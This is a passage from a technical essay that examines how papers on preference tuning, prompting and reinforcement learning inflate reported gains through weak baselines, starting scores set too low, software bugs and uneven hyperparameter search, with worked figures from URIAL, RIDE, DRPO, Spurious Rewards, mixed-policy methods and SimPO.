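| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
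| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The tuned version has the higher average over both turns in all nine pairs, so the paper mainly concludes that URIAL still falls short of tuning. But its first-turn results agree with the earlier ones from just-eval-instruct where the two overlap. In both, the prompted base model beats the tuned version with Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1 and loses to it with Llama-2-7B.

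The opposite results come partly from the different test sets. Only 8% of just-eval-instruct came from MT-Bench, and just-eval-instruct's grades for clarity and engagement favor the style that URIAL's examples demonstrate. Follow-up questions count for half of the MT-Bench score, and including them turns URIAL's two first-turn wins into narrow overall losses.

The tuned opponents had also improved. Between Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, the prompted base model's first-turn score hardly changed, from 7.61 to 7.71, while the tuned version's rose from 7.37 to 8.96. Meta's tuning had presumably become much better. A prompt designed around the models of 2023 may also suit later ones less well, since the prompted Mistral model scored lower in version 0.2 than in version 0.1.

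The weakness on follow-up questions came partly from the prompt, because URIAL's examples all end after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues added follow-ups to those examples, the second-turn score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Leaving the original examples unchanged and adding three new two-turn examples in a separate group worked slightly better, raising the score to 6.71 and closing more than half of the gap to the tuned model's 7.73.

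They also found that much of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings rather than its prompt. With URIAL's repetition penalty and a temperature of 0, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. The base model did much worse at some other settings, while the tuned model's scores barely varied. This robustness is a benefit of tuning, but comparing the models only at one high temperature would make it look like a difference in the quality of their best answers.

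Some papers still report base-model scores that are hard to trust. *SLIME* (2026), which proposes a new preference-tuning method, lists the pretrained Llama-3.2-3B at 1.01 on MT-Bench and its SFT version at 4.56. Since 1 is the lowest possible grade, the base model probably produced no usable answers. A basic prompt might have raised its score enough to remove much of the gain from SFT.

### How far more examples can go

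URIAL has only three examples, but hundreds fit in the context windows of recent models. Zhao and colleagues prompted two models with examples from SkillMix, a high-quality instruction dataset. The longest prompts held over 200 examples for Llama-3.1-8B but only about 50 for Mistral-7B-v0.2. First-turn scores initially rose, but levelled off after 10 to 30 examples and stayed below those of the tuned models. Second-turn scores fell as the number of single-turn examples grew.

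Choosing the examples carefully worked better than adding more. The researchers tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, kept the best, and repeated the search for a fifth and sixth. This raised the first-turn score of Llama-3.1-8B from 6.95 to 7.81, closing nearly two thirds of the gap to the tuned version. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, one extra example closed about half the gap, and further ones did not help.

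These gains are probably overstated, because the search picked examples by their effect on MT-Bench. The Mistral prompt that scored best on MT-Bench lowered the model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 8.2% to 7.5%. The prompts for Llama-3.1-8B carried over, but the improvement was only about one point. The comparison can be biased against the base model by a careless prompt, or in its favour by a prompt search on the test questions.

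The paper's most informative comparison uses the same SkillMix examples either in the prompt or for SFT. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two approaches had almost identical first-turn scores up to 50 examples, after which SFT kept improving. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and SFT needed at least 2,000 to catch up. SFT was clearly better on follow-up questions for both models. Prompting is therefore a strong baseline for SFT on a small dataset, but it can't make use of a large one.

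### RIDE and a weak tuned opponent

Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, revived the claim that a prompted base model can beat its tuned version. They measured how much each candidate example raised a base model's scores, had GPT-4o rewrite the best ones in a more effective style, and searched for good combinations of three. Of the three resulting prompts, one contains only informative answers and the other two include an example about safety. GPT-4o judged the responses.

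| Model | just-eval-instruct | AlpacaEval prompts | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 (tuned) | 4.03 | 4.09 | 6.59 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, informative examples only | 4.55 | 4.56 | 6.74 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, safety example in the common style | 4.55 | 4.52 | 6.43 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, safety example in a refusal style | 4.60 | 4.47 | 6.52 |

The paper claims a win on all three test sets, but on MT-Bench this holds for only one of the three prompts, by 0.15 points on a 10-point scale.

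Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 was also an easy opponent. Hua and colleagues themselves suggest that it may not have had dedicated alignment tuning, and URIAL had already beaten it in 2023. Zhao and colleagues report average MT-Bench scores of 6.85 for v0.1 and 7.64 for its successor, v0.2. Using v0.2 would have been a much harder test, although it also had a newer base model.

On just-eval-instruct, RIDE's best prompt led the tuned model by 0.57, but URIAL led it by 0.47 in the same experiment, so RIDE's new examples added only 0.10. Lin and colleagues, using a different judge, had measured URIAL's lead over the same model at 0.19. A change in the judge or the set-up may therefore have added more to the reported lead than the new examples did.

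### When both sides get a good prompt

Most of these comparisons optimise the prompt for the base model only, which is also an asymmetry, since tuned models respond to better prompts too. *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (Singla, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides figures for a fairer comparison. Its method, DRPO, uses GPT-4-turbo to choose criteria that suit each question, criticise a model's responses against them, and revise the prompt accordingly. It first improves a shared set of example answers, then searches for a system prompt for each model. Each query comes with the two most relevant examples.

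The researchers applied DRPO to both base and tuned models, and GPT-4 Turbo graded the responses on just-eval-instruct, excluding the safety score. The table shows the tuned model's lead, which is negative where the base model scored higher.

| Model | Basic prompt for both | DRPO for the base model only | DRPO for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.56 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-70B | 2.05 | −0.16 | 0.13 |
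| Llama-3-8B | 2.24 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

The abstract's claim that base models outperform their tuned counterparts comes from the middle column, and even there it does not hold for Llama-3-8B. When both sides get an optimised prompt, the tuned model ties in one comparison and wins in two. It still loses most of its original lead, so prompting could have produced much of the apparent gain from tuning. Its remaining advantage is again largest for the newest model. The prompts used in the search came from collections that also supply the test set, which may have inflated the scores on both sides.

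Later work also finds that tuned models benefit from better prompts. *P-Aligner* (2025) rewrites users' instructions before a model answers them. This improved a Gemma 2 model's results by 8.69% on average, even though SimPO had already been used to preference-tune the model. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) gave base and instruction-tuned models the same 32 retrieved examples for classifying illicit promotion. The tuned version performed better in all three model families.

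Whether a good prompt reduces the benefit of training can depend on how that benefit is measured. In a chemistry experiment reported in *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025), fine-tuning raised the share of chemically valid answers from 15.7% to 72.1% with basic prompts and from 50.3% to 97.4% with optimised ones. The paper describes these as 4.6-fold and 1.9-fold improvements and infers diminishing returns. However, training helped more with optimised prompts when measured by the odds of a valid answer, which rose 37-fold, compared with 14-fold for basic prompts.

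Giving a base model and a tuned model the same prompt can be unfair, because a base model needs a document to continue and a tuned model expects a chat format. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tested 14 prompt variants in a study of 120 pairs of base and tuned models. When looser wording replaced a structured ending, the probability that base models assigned to the valid choices fell from about 90% to below 10%. A fair comparison therefore gives each model a prompt in its own format and puts the same amount of search into finding each prompt.

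## The model before training: when the starting point is scored too low

Factors other than the prompt also affect the score a paper reports for its starting model. If the researchers underestimate that score, training appears to achieve more than it did. Choosing too early a starting point, such as a model that has not yet had SFT, also exaggerates the gain from training.

The second mistake is possible in any preference fine-tuning paper. The clearest evidence of the first mistake comes from a related field, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

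### Expert examples and expert preferences

In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), Sencar, Beka and colleagues trained three versions of one model and compared every pair, which shows where the improvement came from. They wanted an Arabic–English model whose answers would be consistent with Islamic ethics, theology and law. Over about a year, seven experts looked for questions that existing models answered badly and wrote, edited or approved better answers, producing 2,782 example responses for SFT and 5,386 preference pairs.

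All three versions began as Gemma 3-4B, with further pretraining on 50 billion tokens of Arabic and English. They then went through SFT on about 2.9 million general examples and DPO on about 190,000 general preference pairs. "Baseline" received no other training. "SFT-Only" also had the experts' examples in its SFT data, and "SFT+DPO" had both those examples and the experts' preference pairs.

These names are easy to misread, because SFT-Only was also trained with DPO. The experiment compares additions to the training data, so it can't show whether DPO itself is worth using.

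Three senior scholars, who had led the expert teams, judged pairs of responses to 150 new prompts without knowing which model had written which. Each scholar judged every pair and could call a tie or decide that both responses had failed. In the last column, a tie or a joint failure earns half credit.

| Comparison | Judgments | First wins | Second wins | Tie | Both fail | Second model's win rate with half credit |
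|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline against SFT-Only | 450 | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% | 68% |
| Baseline against SFT+DPO | 448 | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% | 67% |
| SFT-Only against SFT+DPO | 450 | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% | 54% |

The first row shows that the expert examples alone could produce the whole improvement in the second row. If the paper had reported only the second row, the expert preferences would have seemed to contribute to a large improvement. In the direct comparison, the model with the added preference pairs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers took a majority vote on each prompt (p = 0.166).

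The indirect evidence even slightly favors SFT-Only. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two results against the Baseline imply that SFT+DPO should beat SFT-Only about 48% of the time, but it won about 54% in the direct comparison. The gap could easily be noise, especially as the judges hardly agreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for unanimity, was 0.14 overall and 0.04 in the direct comparison.

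I would not conclude that the preference pairs were useless. They shared 2,243 prompts with the examples, and in 91% of them the preferred response was an expert's answer, so the SFT stage had presumably taught most of those answers already. Only the rejected responses were new. Sencar and colleagues did not train a model on the expert pairs without the expert examples. Such a model might have improved nearly as much, in which case the improvement would be attributed to whichever data was used first.

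Part of the improved models' large wins over the Baseline may also be due to length alone. Responses averaged 340 words for SFT-Only and 335 for SFT+DPO, against 152 for the Baseline, and longer responses tended to win. The experts wanted more context and explanation, so some of the extra length was intended. The direct comparison of the two improved models does not have this problem, because their responses are about equally long.

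### Gains that another model supplies

Even a comparison with the right SFT checkpoint can overstate the gain from preference fine-tuning. A preference dataset contains good responses that the checkpoint may not have seen, and a model could learn from these by imitation. A useful control is to give the same checkpoint more SFT on the preferred responses alone. If this works as well as DPO, the new responses helped and the preference comparisons added nothing. Rafailov and colleagues included this control in their dialogue experiment.

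Credit can also go astray through the reference policy. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, proposed a variant of DPO called HyPO. It changes how DPO uses the reference policy. Let Δ be the log-probability a model gives the preferred response minus the log-probability it gives the rejected one. DPO gives each pair a training weight of

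$$w = \sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\pi - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

Suppose that β is 1, the reference policy has a margin of −3 and the model in training has a margin of −1. The model still ranks the pair wrongly, but by less than the reference policy does, so DPO gives the pair a weight of only 0.12. HyPO replaces the reference policy's margin, Δ_ref, with zero whenever it is negative, which raises the weight to 0.73, so the pair continues to have a strong effect on training.

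The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, starting from either their own SFT model or Meta's instruction-tuned version. The win rates below are length-controlled win rates from AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | From their SFT model | From Meta's instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 40.9% |
| SimPO | 30.7% | 46.0% |
| HyPO without the improved reference policy | 29.3% | 45.3% |
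| HyPO | 34.7% | 49.5% |

HyPO replaced the usual reference policy with a model of the same architecture that had already been trained on preferences with SimPO. Without this model, HyPO's score fell by 5.4 points in one setting and 4.2 in the other, about half of its lead over DPO. It then scored slightly below SimPO in length-corrected win rates and slightly above it in uncorrected ones. So a large part of HyPO's advantage came from preference fine-tuning done before the HyPO run began.

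Yuan and colleagues disclose all this and ran the ablation themselves. They also compared HyPO with DPO using the same SFT checkpoint and DPO's usual settings for both, and HyPO won 55.9% of the time. This modest improvement is a fairer measure of what the change to the loss achieves.

DPO scores 16.6 points higher in the second column than in the first, presumably in large part because it started from a better model. The paper's main results rank nine methods but omit the starting models, so they don't show how much any method improved the score.

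### A parallel case: checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. Unlike preference fine-tuning, it doesn't involve comparing two responses, and researchers usually report the share of problems solved instead of a win rate. But they also report its benefit as an improvement over the starting model, and exact scoring makes it easier to catch a starting score that is too low.

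Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven popular papers that reported gains from RLVR or related methods, some using surprisingly poor rewards or no external reward. They found that most of the papers gave the starting models scores well below those in the developers' own reports or in standardised evaluations. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than its starting model does when properly evaluated.

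They suggest mundane causes. A grading program may look for the final answer in a box, so a base model that works out the right number but doesn't box it gets no credit. An unsuitable sampling temperature or a low limit on response length can also lower the score. Once training teaches the model the test's conventions, its score jumps, although its mathematics may be no better. A few examples in the prompt could have taught it the same conventions without any training.

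*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, improves greatly even when the rewards are random or wrong. The test was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The paper reported a score of about 49% for the untrained model. Chandak and colleagues preferred 64.3%, from a standardised evaluation, and two other research teams had measured about 64% and 65%.

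The first column of figures below is the paper's reported gain. The other two are calculated from it and the two starting scores.

| What training rewarded | Reported gain in points | Score after training | Lead over a starting score of 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right format only | 16.4 | about 65% | about 1 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 | about 70% | about 6 |
| The correct answer to a single example | 24.4 | about 73% | about 9 |
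| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | about 74% | about 9 |
| The model's own majority answer | 26.5 | about 76% | about 11 |
| Correct answers | 28.8 | about 78% | about 14 |

Rewarding the right format brought the model to about 65%, almost exactly the higher starting score. We would expect this result if the training had fixed only the format.

The higher starting score also changes how the rewards compare with one another. Random rewards produce about three quarters of the gain that correct rewards do when measured from the paper's own starting score, but less than half when measured from the higher one. The lower starting score adds the same 15 points to every gain, so small and large gains look more alike.

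Another of the seven papers, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), reports that training on one problem raised the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. In a later standardised evaluation, the same model scored 66.7% on MATH problems before this training. If the two tests are comparable, the gain shrinks from nearly 38 points to about 7.

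### Is the comparison itself fair?

Chandak and colleagues compared published scores without running any models themselves. Their comparison is open to the objection that the starting score comes from one evaluation and the trained score from another. A better evaluation might have added 15 points to both scores, in which case the original gains would be correct and only the absolute scores would be wrong.

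They accepted that testing every model in the same way would be better, but to their knowledge the papers had not released the trained models. Their main point was the narrower one that a higher score is not evidence of better reasoning if better settings can raise the score as much as training does.

The objection is reasonable, but I doubt the scores before and after training were too low by the same amount. Adding 15 points would put the model trained on random rewards at about 86%, while Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 83.2% on MATH problems in the standardised evaluation mentioned above. It would be odd if random rewards did better than the developer's full training programme.

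There is also direct evidence that 49% understates what the untrained model could do. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first 80% of each problem's text and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reached the right answer on 58.0% of MATH-500, compared with 49% in *Spurious Rewards*, where it was given the full problems.

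This result is a concern for everyone who uses MATH-500. Under the same conditions, the same model got no problems right from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, and a small Llama model scored only 2.8% on MATH-500. This is probably because Qwen's pretraining data included many of the MATH-500 problems. If so, some of the improvement from training may come from the model recalling answers it has already seen, and even a carefully measured starting score reflects memory as well as ability.

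That would also explain why, as *Spurious Rewards* reports, the strange rewards often failed to help other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise attribute conflicting conclusions about reinforcement learning to differences in how well the task already suits the model.

### Testing the trained models again

Tu and colleagues ran about 40 open models through one evaluation, which Chandak and colleagues could not do. They drew 32 answers to each problem and averaged the results, using the same checking program and the same family of prompts throughout. They scored several trained models as well as the model they were trained from, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so readers can calculate gains from scores measured in the same way.

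| Model | AIME 2024, published score | AIME 2024, standardised score | Gain over the starting model, standardised | Average of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 31.2% | | 49.5% |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 30.9% | −0.2 | 49.0% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 31.5% | +0.3 | 50.7% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 38.5% | +7.4 | 55.6% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, version 1 | 48.1% | 45.6% | +14.5 | 60.2% |

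Here the trained models' published scores were too high, which exaggerates a gain just as a low starting score does. Comparing Open-RS3's published 46.7% with the standardised starting score gives an improvement of more than 15 points, but there is no improvement when both models are evaluated the same way. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and 46.7% is 14 out of 30. Tu and colleagues estimate that the random seed and sampling settings alone can move such a score by 3 to 5 points in either direction.

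Open-RS3's training may still have been useful. The trained model's typical response was about a fifth shorter than the starting model's, at nearly the same accuracy, but a table of accuracy gains does not show the shorter responses.

DeepScaleR and Nemotron, by contrast, clearly improved on the starting model. Before the standardised test, Open-RS3 had appeared ahead of DeepScaleR and close to Nemotron. Testing the models the same way separated large gains from negligible ones, which is more useful than distrusting all published gains.

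On another contest, AMC 2023, Nemotron's developers reported a score of 79.3%, lower than the 85.7% that Tu and colleagues measured. Tu and colleagues warn that the differences between published and remeasured scores have several causes, because some papers report a single attempt per problem and others average many. The mismatch is worse when a trained model gets several attempts at each problem and the starting model gets one or only a few. Their proposed minimum reporting standard therefore includes matching the number of attempts.

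Evaluators can also mistake a model's willingness to answer for ability. In a test of factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 questions unanswered. A version with SFT on reasoning examples left 102 unanswered, and one trained with reinforcement learning left 103. On the questions all three attempted, their accuracy was 12.5%, 10.5% and 10.0%, respectively. Someone who compared only the first and last models might credit reinforcement learning with making the model answer more, although SFT alone had the same effect. If the test gives no credit for admitting ignorance, the cautious starting model may also score lower than its knowledge deserves.

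### Two bugs that weakened SFT

The starting model itself can also be defective, whereas in the cases above only the comparison was at fault. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two software bugs that had damaged the SFT baselines in a series of papers.

Those papers concerned mixed-policy methods. The standard way to train a reasoning model is SFT on worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning. Mixed-policy methods combine the two, for example by inserting an expert's solution among the model's own attempts. Their developers reported that this worked better than both SFT alone and the standard sequence.

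The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a software library that helps large models fit into limited memory. A batch of training examples is often too big to process at once, so the software splits it into micro-batches. It computes a gradient for each one, the direction in which to change the model's weights, and adds the gradients together. The optimiser then uses the total to make one update. To save GPU memory, DeepSpeed can keep the optimiser in the computer's main memory.

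From September 2024, this option sent the optimiser only the gradient from the first micro-batch. The GPU added up the rest correctly, but the total never reached the optimiser. With eight micro-batches per update, seven eighths of the examples would have had no effect on the model. The program reported no error, and the model still learned something from the remaining eighth.

The other bug concerned averaging. SFT should average the loss over all response tokens in the batch. OpenRLHF, a popular training framework, averaged within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages. If mini-batch k has n_k response tokens with losses ℓ, and there are K mini-batches, the two versions are

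$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{intended}} = \frac{\sum_{k}\sum_{i}\ell_{k,i}}{\sum_{k} n_k}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{faulty}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i}\ell_{k,i}$$

The two versions agree only when every mini-batch has the same number of response tokens. If one mini-batch has 100 and another has 900, the faulty version gives each token in the smaller one nine times as much weight as each token in the larger one. The mistake came from pretraining software, where it does no harm because developers pack the text into equal lengths. In SFT, responses vary in length, so nearly every update is slightly wrong.

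Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, the same data the mixed-policy papers used. They fixed the bugs separately and together, training each version three times, and checked the results against verl, a framework that does not use DeepSpeed. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests and one test of general knowledge.

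| SFT version | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging repaired | 49.1 |
| Optimiser repaired | 53.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

The repaired version closely matches verl, which is good evidence that no other large fault remained. The optimiser bug accounts for most of the 5.7-point loss.

The mixed-policy methods ran in verl, so the optimiser bug could not affect them and weakened only the baseline they were compared with. The error was so damaging because it was one-sided; a bug that lowered all the scores equally might have left the comparison roughly intact.

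Researchers use the same libraries for preference fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues, for example, ran their DPO experiments with DeepSpeed and TRL. The bug can only affect runs that keep the optimiser in main memory, and nothing suggests that theirs did. If an SFT checkpoint was affected, part of DPO's apparent gain might come from making up for what SFT had failed to teach.

### What happened to the mixed-policy results

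We can use published scores on the same six tests to calculate how far each of five mixed-policy methods leads the SFT model before and after the repairs.

| Method | Published average | Lead over SFT with both bugs | Lead over repaired SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | 52.7 | +4.3 | −1.3 |
| ReLIFT | 52.6 | +4.2 | −1.4 |
| Prefix-RFT | 53.8 | +5.4 | −0.2 |
| HPT | 53.8 | +5.5 | −0.1 |
| SRFT | 55.9 | +7.5 | +1.9 |

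Four of the five methods no longer beat plain SFT. When Limozin and colleagues added 500 steps of reinforcement learning to a properly trained SFT model, its average rose to 58.9, ahead of all five. A version with only 50 steps also beat all five on mathematics and used less computation than LUFFY or ReLIFT.

Poor tuning, rather than the bugs, weakened SRFT's original SFT baseline. The paper used a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers did and a batch twice as large. Limozin and colleagues got an average of 48.3 with those settings and 53.8 with the usual ones, a difference about as large as the effect of the two bugs together.

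The corrected SFT model scored lower than the mixed-policy methods outside mathematics. It averaged 52.4 on three tests, while their published averages were between 57.8 and 62.5. Its 24.6% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, is no better than guessing. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the lost performance, raising the average to 59.9, but SRFT still scored higher. The title's claim that SFT followed by reinforcement learning "outperforms" mixed-policy methods is therefore true of mathematics but not of every test in the paper.

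The researchers also retrained two of the rival methods, and both scored lower than in their original papers. Their version of LUFFY averaged 46.3 on six mathematics tests, compared with the published 50.1, and their version of ReLIFT also fell short of its published scores. They trained each only once, because of the cost, and used the original settings in newer software that might have needed different ones. The comparison with the published scores therefore deserves more weight. The standard pipeline also leads in that comparison, scoring 57.0 on the mathematics tests against 53.2 for SRFT, the best of its rivals.

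On Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model with much less mathematical training, the gap was far larger. SFT alone averaged 33.9 on five mathematics tests, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 43.7. The best mixed-policy method, HPT, scored 21.5. Reinforcement learning can reward correct solutions only if the model sometimes produces them. After SFT, the Llama model earned about 60% of the available reward from the start, while LUFFY and ReLIFT began near zero and never passed 30%.

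Some of that gap may come from the prompt. Earlier researchers gave Llama a simplified prompt because, they reported, it could not follow the full one. Limozin and colleagues found that it followed the full prompt without difficulty after proper SFT. They suspect that the earlier researchers mistook an effect of poor SFT for a limitation of the model.

Limozin and colleagues could not confirm every detail of the older baselines. ReLIFT used a framework with the same bugs, but its configuration had not been released, and HPT gave few details of its SFT. The results also don't show that mixing the two kinds of training is a bad idea. A mixed-policy stage might still improve a model that has already had proper SFT, but none of the papers tested this because they aimed to replace the two-stage pipeline.

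## SimPO and the other DPO variants: who tuned the baseline

A correctly implemented baseline can still be weak if researchers didn't tune its settings thoroughly. These include the learning rate, β and the temperature at which the trained model generates answers. If researchers searched more thoroughly for good settings for the rival method, the comparison has a tuning asymmetry. Less obvious forms of asymmetry arise when researchers try a better range of values for one method or copy the rival's score from an older paper.

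DPO variants are especially prone to this problem. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025) studied more than ten of them and noted that each was claimed to outperform the original. Most variants change only a term or two in the loss, and their reported leads are often a few points, a difference that hyperparameter search alone can produce.

### How search alone produces a gain

Suppose two methods are identical except in name. Their scores vary with the settings and follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2. A researcher tries ten settings for the "new" method, reports the best score, and runs the "old" method once with settings from an earlier paper. The best of ten trials averages about 23.1 and the single run averages 20, so the new method appears to be about 3 points better.

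| Trials | Average score of the best trial | Apparent gain over one trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 21.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 23.1 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 23.3 | 3.3 |
| 48 | 24.5 | 4.5 |

If the scores vary because some settings really are better, the winning model will score about 23 again on a second test, and the only mistake is to credit the method instead of the search. If they vary because of random seeds or the choice of test prompts, its score will fall back to about 20.

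Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Show Your Work* (2019), which predates DPO. They wanted researchers to report the expected best score as a function of the number of trials n. One can estimate it from the trials already run:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_{v} v\,\Big(\hat P(V\le v)^n-\hat P(V<v)^n\Big)$$

The sum runs over the distinct scores v, and the two probabilities are the shares of trials that scored at most v and less than v. Curves for two methods show which is better after one trial, after ten, and so on. Dodge and colleagues found several published comparisons whose conclusions would have changed with a larger or smaller search budget.

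### What SimPO changes in DPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed one of the best-known variants. Its loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. There are three differences from DPO. SimPO has no reference policy, it divides each log-probability by the response's length, and it asks the preferred response to lead by a margin γ.

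A preferred response of 200 tokens might have a total log-probability of −150, and a rejected one of 100 tokens might have −80. The model gives the rejected response a far higher total probability, but the preferred one has the better average per token, −0.75 against −0.80. SimPO's reward uses this average, so it ranks the pair correctly. With β at 2, though, the preferred response's reward is only 0.1 higher, which is below a margin of 1.6, so the pair's training weight stays high.

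Meng and colleagues chose average log-probability because it is close to what a model maximises when it generates text. DPO's loss compares the model's probability for each response with the reference policy's, which can rank responses differently. Among training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by DPO's measure, the rejected response had the higher average log-probability almost half the time. Dropping the reference policy also cut training time by about 20% compared with a basic DPO implementation.

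### The results and the search behind them

The researchers tested SimPO from four starting points. For the two "Base" settings, they ran SFT on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B themselves, then trained on the UltraFeedback preference data. For the two "Instruct" settings, they started from the developers' own instruction-tuned models. Each of these models generated five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and the researchers paired the responses that the reward model PairRM scored highest and lowest.

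The first version of the SimPO paper, from May 2024, included DPO and four related methods as baselines. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and KTO learns from individual responses labelled good or bad instead of pairs. ORPO combines imitation and preference learning in a single loss, and R-DPO adds a length penalty to DPO.

Each result cell below gives the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate against an older GPT-4 on Arena-Hard. The second column is the number of method-specific settings in the paper's search range times the four learning rates the researchers searched for every method.

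| Method | Settings in the search range | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | | 8.4 / 1.3 | 17.1 / 12.6 | 6.2 / 3.3 | 26.0 / 22.3 |
| DPO | 12 | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 40.3 / 32.6 |
| IPO | 16 | 11.8 / 7.5 | 20.3 / 16.2 | 14.4 / 17.8 | 35.6 / 30.5 |
| KTO | 12 | 13.1 / 5.6 | 24.5 / 17.9 | 14.2 / 12.5 | 33.1 / 26.4 |
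| ORPO | 16 | 14.7 / 7.0 | 24.5 / 20.8 | 12.2 / 10.8 | 28.5 / 25.8 |
| R-DPO | 48 | 17.4 / 8.0 | 27.3 / 16.1 | 17.6 / 17.2 | 41.1 / 33.1 |
| SimPO | 48 | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 | 22.0 / 23.4 | 44.7 / 33.8 |

SimPO led the best baseline by 3.6 to 4.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 0.2 to 6.2 on Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval win rates have standard errors of a little over one point, so the smallest of these leads might be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain four leads in the same direction.

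Meng and colleagues warned that earlier papers may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported weak baselines, and they say they tuned every method thoroughly. With this tuning, most of the older variants lost their advantage over DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, four older variants beat DPO in only 3 of 16 comparisons, and all three wins were by R-DPO. The ranking depends on the benchmark, though. When training started from Mistral-Instruct, ORPO and KTO both lost to DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but beat it on Arena-Hard.

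The search was still uneven, because SimPO has two settings of its own and DPO has one. If all the variation in scores between combinations of settings were random, trying 48 combinations instead of 12 would raise the best score by about 0.6 standard deviations. That is 1.2 points if the standard deviation is 2, as in the example above. SimPO led DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.8 to 6.4 points, so the variation would have to be much larger for the extra trials to explain its lead.

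R-DPO provides a better check because its search range was as large as SimPO's, and SimPO still beat it by 3.6 to 4.8 points. For Llama-3-Base, the researchers also tested DPO at five sampling temperatures and used the best one for every method, which if anything favoured DPO. So the number of trials probably accounts for a small part of SimPO's lead in these experiments.

The range of values searched may matter more than their number, because trying equally many values for each method can still miss one method's best settings. SimPO's selected margin was at the top of its range for Mistral-Base and at the bottom for Mistral-Instruct, so a wider search might have improved SimPO. DPO's range for β went no lower than 0.01, and the researchers found that smaller values could improve performance in the Mistral-Base setting.

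### What changed in the later versions

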